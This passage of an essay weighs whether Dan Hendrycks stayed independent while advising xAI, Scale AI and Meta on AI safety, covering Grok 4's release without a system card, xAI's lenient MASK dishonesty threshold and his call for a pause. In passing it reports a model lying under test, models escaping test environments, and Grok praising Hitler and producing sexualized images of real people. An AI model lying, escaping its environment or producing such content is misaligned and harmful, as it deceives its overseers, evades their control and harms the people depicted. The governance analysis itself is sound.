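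The Center was already working with Scale AI before Hendrycks became the company's adviser. He said in his statement that the two had spent the past year collaborating on research and evaluating the safety and abilities of models. Together they developed Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge that AI companies now use to advertise their models. A nonprofit that builds tests needs money, data and people to write questions. If Scale AI supplied much of this, a falling-out could have hurt the Center even though its director would have lost only $12.

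The conflict of interest that caused Hendrycks the most trouble came from his investment in Gray Swan, which makes tools for checking AI models for risks, rather than from his work with xAI, Scale AI or Meta. In 2024, while he was an investor, he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Critics pointed out that the bill would require companies to use auditing tools, so Gray Swan might gain customers from a law he had helped to write.

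Hendrycks replied that he would divest from Gray Swan and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He may well have given up more money by divesting than he gave up in salary at xAI. However, he announced the divestment only after the criticism, and the date and price of any sale do not seem to be public. An adviser with shares in an auditing company may profit when people take the risks more seriously, so divesting removed a different bias from the usual one.

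The bill is still some evidence of independence, because it would have put legal duties on the leading AI companies, including one that Hendrycks was advising at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Musk had supported it, unlike most of the industry, but he had been calling for stricter AI regulation for about a decade and might have backed it without Hendrycks's advice.

### xAI's risk framework

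xAI published a draft framework for managing the risks of its models in February 2025 and a final version that August. Hendrycks's part in writing it is not on record, but the framework relies on tests from his nonprofit. The Center and Scale AI had helped to create WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure.

This could be a sign of his influence, or xAI may simply have used well-known tests that had few substitutes. Either way, Hendrycks faced what accountants call a self-review threat, because judging how well the framework worked would partly mean judging the Center's own research.

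The framework's limits matter more than its choice of tests, and at least one was lenient. xAI accepted any dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, so a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. Outsiders can't tell whether an adviser argued for a much stricter limit and lost, or thought it sensible to begin with one that current models could meet.

### Grok 4

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading AI companies normally publish with a new model. The year before, at an international summit in Seoul, xAI had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Days before the release, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologized.

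Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not answer questions about whether a system card existed. Hendrycks responded publicly to the criticism, denying that xAI had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model can help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, but he did not give the results.

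Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but his questions were reasonable, and Hendrycks's reply did not answer them.

Suppose there was a 20% chance that the tests had found something worrying. If Hendrycks would have posted the same sentence whatever the results, then a reader who believed it should still have put the chance at 20%. The post was useful evidence against the claim that xAI had tested nothing, but it gave readers no information about whether Grok 4 was safe.

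Confidentiality may explain why he stopped there, since an adviser often cannot publish a company's test results, but it doesn't explain why he spoke at all. An adviser who may reveal that tests took place, but not how they turned out, can easily give the public only the reassuring information. Here the reassurance came from a critic who looked independent and took a token salary, while the company itself kept quiet. The ICAEW's code would class this danger as advocacy, and a salary of a dollar a year does not reduce it.

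xAI did publish a short safety report on Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. Hendrycks may have pressed for it, or the public criticism may have been enough. That summer, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that every major AI company, xAI included, still lacked a robust safety strategy. Two years with a safety adviser had not made xAI an exception, though it's impossible to say how it would have behaved without one.

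### Silence about Grok and criticism of Anthropic

Hendrycks stayed at xAI after the Hitler episode and after another scandal around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children. His staying doesn't show that he approved, because any objections he made to the company would normally have been private.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* gives a rough idea of what Hendrycks chose to discuss in public. He shared the byline on twelve issues between June and late November 2026. Four of the headlines concerned trouble at OpenAI or Anthropic, such as models escaping from their test environments. Only one headline mentioned xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, and it was about new products. That issue, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, so Hendrycks put his name to coverage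 of at least one company he was advising.

Headlines are weak evidence of bias, because an issue may discuss a company without naming it in the headline, and OpenAI and Anthropic had several of the year's most serious incidents. A better test is how someone treats similar conduct at two companies. Hendrycks defended xAI's testing after the company broke its promise to report on its models' risks, but when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, his nonprofit organized a statement calling it unsafe.

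These failures are not equivalent, and someone could reasonably think Anthropic's was worse. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also defends singling out Anthropic on the ground that the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That reason has some merit, but Musk has spent years warning that AI threatens humanity's existence while building it as fast as he can, so the charge of hypocrisy would fit xAI nearly as well. The statement's introduction also accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing, but the part that people signed names only Anthropic.

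The statement is hard to dismiss as a favour to Musk, because most of the signatories have no obvious reason to help xAI. They numbered more than 1,000 within a week and include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and people who want AI development to speed up. Babuschkin, whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, also signed, but he had since left to run another company. The breadth of support shows only that many people agreed with the accusation, not why the Center chose this target. Hendrycks alleged that other safety groups stayed quiet about Anthropic to protect their funding, so he should expect people to ask about his own ties.

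The Center for AI Safety could have been clearer about its part. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the Center "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the Center had led it. Both can be true, but a reader of the release alone might not realize that an adviser to Anthropic's competitors ran the organization behind the statement.

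Hendrycks was no longer an adviser when he spoke in New York that day. But recruiting Nobel laureates and Fields medallists takes more than a few hours, so he was almost certainly preparing the statement while he still advised at least one of Anthropic's competitors.

### The call for a pause

The conference was the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the moderator introduced Hendrycks as someone who had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. Hendrycks explained that he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but after companies had blocked such rules for years, he thought "a more blunt intervention" was necessary.

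He wanted an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure and reliable. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

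The proposal is hard to see as a favour to the companies Hendrycks had been advising. A pause would have stopped all companies from training bigger models, including xAI and Meta, which were behind the leaders. Scale AI sells training data, so it would probably have lost business.

His reason for leaving is more puzzling, because he knew about the main constraint, competitive pressure, before he started. In 2023 he told TIME that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor" and said he had raised them with Musk at their first meeting. According to Hendrycks, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks expected xAI to become a leading company anyway and preferred to be there advising it on safety.

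Something must have changed his mind about whether that was worthwhile. The pressure may have been worse than he expected, or private advice may have achieved less. Politics had also changed. He told the audience that the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that people in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. An adviser who sees a better chance to influence the government has less reason to stay with a company, even if the company has treated him well.

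### What his terms removed

| What he could depend on | What his terms changed | What remained or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Left him almost nothing to lose at xAI and Scale AI | His pay at Meta |
| Equity | Removed a direct stake in xAI and Scale AI | Any stake in Meta, and the details of his sale of Gray Swan |
| Dismissal | Made it cheaper for him | Whether the companies needed a reason to dismiss him |
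| Personal ties | Nothing | His relationships with Musk and Wang, and the Center's joint research |
| Information | Nothing | Which models and test results he saw, and what he could disclose |
| Authority | Nothing | Whether he could delay a release or go over a manager's head |

Hendrycks had not met Musk when he first approached xAI, but by late 2024 Goldman was describing the two as close. She also suggested that Hendrycks could give Scale AI connections throughout the industry and perhaps help its relations with the incoming Trump administration, which Musk was about to join. His usefulness to Scale AI therefore depended partly on staying on good terms with Musk, the head of xAI.

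There is little public evidence about Hendrycks's authority. If the engineer who sued xAI is right that a co-founder rejected the safeguards he asked for, having Hendrycks as an adviser did not prevent that. Hendrycks may never have heard about the dispute, since an adviser with a full-time job elsewhere could easily miss it unless someone at the company told him.

### Free to leave, or useful to the companies

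Hendrycks's defenders can point to several things he did that would have been awkward for an adviser who needed xAI's money. He helped draft a law that would have regulated the industry. His nonprofit made that same engineer its president. This was a bold choice while its director was advising xAI, even if it did not know the engineer was about to sue. Hendrycks then gave up all his advisory roles on a single day and publicly called for a pause that would hurt every company he had worked with.

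Leaving xAI and Scale AI cost Hendrycks $13 a year, so his terms gave him almost no financial reason to stay. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of courage than that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million to keep the right to criticize OpenAI. Hendrycks still stayed for three years and four months, which suggests that he valued his influence over the companies much more than anything they could have paid him.

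A less flattering account is that the companies benefited from his reputation. For $1 a year, xAI could call a leading critic of the AI race its safety adviser. When he contributed to a conference in Singapore in 2025, SCAI listed him as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentioned his main job only in the biography below. Three months later, he answered critics of Grok 4. His role gave people who trusted his judgement some reason to think better of xAI, although they could not see whether it took his advice.

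His own explanation for leaving partly supports this account. If AI companies are too constrained to improve matters much, an adviser to one of them probably could not either, and the reassurance people took from his presence was partly misplaced. He may have prevented things that nobody outside xAI has heard about. If his confidentiality terms allow, he could help settle how much difference he made by publishing a list of his recommendations, with dates and the company's responses.
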